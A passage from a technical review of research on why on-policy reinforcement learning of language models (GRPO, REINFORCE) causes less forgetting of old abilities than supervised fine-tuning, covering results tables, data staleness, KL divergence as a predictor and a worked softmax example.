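| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

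REINFORCE often learned less than supervised training, which could partly explain why it forgot less. GRPO on Countdown is the more convincing comparison, because it learned far more than supervised training with no measurable forgetting. On instruction following, supervised training gained the most in both models, and this extra learning may account for part of its extra forgetting.

The low forgetting does not seem to depend on GRPO's KL penalty. Chen and colleagues got similar results without the penalty, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following, and Shenfeld and colleagues never used one. Both studies also found low forgetting without GRPO's way of estimating advantages, which fits poorly with the 2025 proposal by Lai and colleagues that this method protects old abilities.

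### How recent the data has to be

Chen and colleagues also varied when the model generated its data. When they sampled every response from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data), the model showed severe forgetting. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch mostly prevented this. In tests on two Qwen models, with instruction following and general knowledge as the trained tasks, this second method matched or beat the accuracy of supervised training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

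One epoch covered 12,000 to 13,000 prompts in batches of 128, so the data could be roughly a hundred updates old, or more if the filter kept several responses per prompt. Some of the asynchronous systems described earlier collapsed at a lag of 8. A likely reason is that those systems also trained on failures, whose penalty is unbounded, while these runs trained only on successes. The tasks and learning rates also differed, so these results don't establish a general limit on staleness.

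In the first epoch, both methods train on correct responses from the initial model, so most of the difference in forgetting must arise later, unless other settings differed. The second pass over old responses may cause more forgetting than the first, but confirming this would require measurements within the first epoch.

Recent data doesn't always protect the model from forgetting. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues gave the model one peak for old knowledge and another to move towards a new task. On-policy training moved the second peak and left the first nearly intact. As they placed the new target further away, the model also began to forget under on-policy training. When the model started with a single peak, it forgot slightly more with on-policy training than with supervised training, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64.

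### Is the distance from the starting model what matters?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output distribution on the new task, measured by the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. Their main test used a small network trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so each image had several correct answers. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on the clothing pictures.

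The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and 71% in the language models. Supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So training on data from another source need not cause more forgetting than training on the model's own data, provided that it changes the model's predictions only slightly. In both studies, training on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning also kept forgetting low.

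Chen and colleagues question the law that KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. On the two smaller models, they compared supervised training on the model's own initial answers with training on the larger model's answers. In four of the six comparisons, the method with the larger KL divergence forgot less. These reversals are stronger evidence than the correlation, which pools tasks with very different KL values, often in the hundreds on Countdown but mostly below 50 on general knowledge. Pooling such tasks can hide a strong relationship within each one. They also estimated the divergence from just 100 examples. GRPO still had the smallest KL divergence in every case, so the disagreement is about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting, not whether on-policy training keeps it smaller.

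Shenfeld and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. They prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges, under certain conditions, to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. The proof treats training as alternating between two steps, each carried to completion. The first step finds the nearest distribution that always succeeds, and the second fits the policy to it.

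On-policy training with small gradient steps on a softmax can stay near its starting policy without finding the nearest policy that always succeeds. Suppose A and B are both correct, C is wrong, and the policy starts at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The nearest policy that always succeeds drops C and rescales the rest to about (0.22, 0.78, 0), at a KL divergence of 0.11 from the start. But the expected logit changes in REINFORCE are (+0.02, +0.07, −0.09), so B's lead over A grows although both earn the same reward. By the time C's probability has fallen to 0.3 per cent, the policy is about (0.06, 0.94, 0.003), at a divergence of 0.20. Supervised training on answers that are A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent ends much farther from the start, at a divergence of 0.86.

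These studies give little evidence about which computations change. In the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict forgetting from the size of the weight changes (R² between 0.34 and 0.58) and from changes in internal activations (R² of 0.52 to 0.55). Both were much worse predictors than the change in outputs, and neither identifies the features that gained or lost influence. They also checked a claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. When they used more precise arithmetic, the trained model performed the same but no weights were left unchanged, so the apparent sparsity came from rounding away small updates.

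Neither study tests whether importance ratios reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after sampling in their GRPO runs, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study methods that keep generating data but train on it off-policy. With full coverage, an exact ratio should, on average, protect old abilities as well as on-policy data does. But if the answers came from a much larger model, most whole-response ratios would be close to zero, and the model might forget little simply because it was barely learning.
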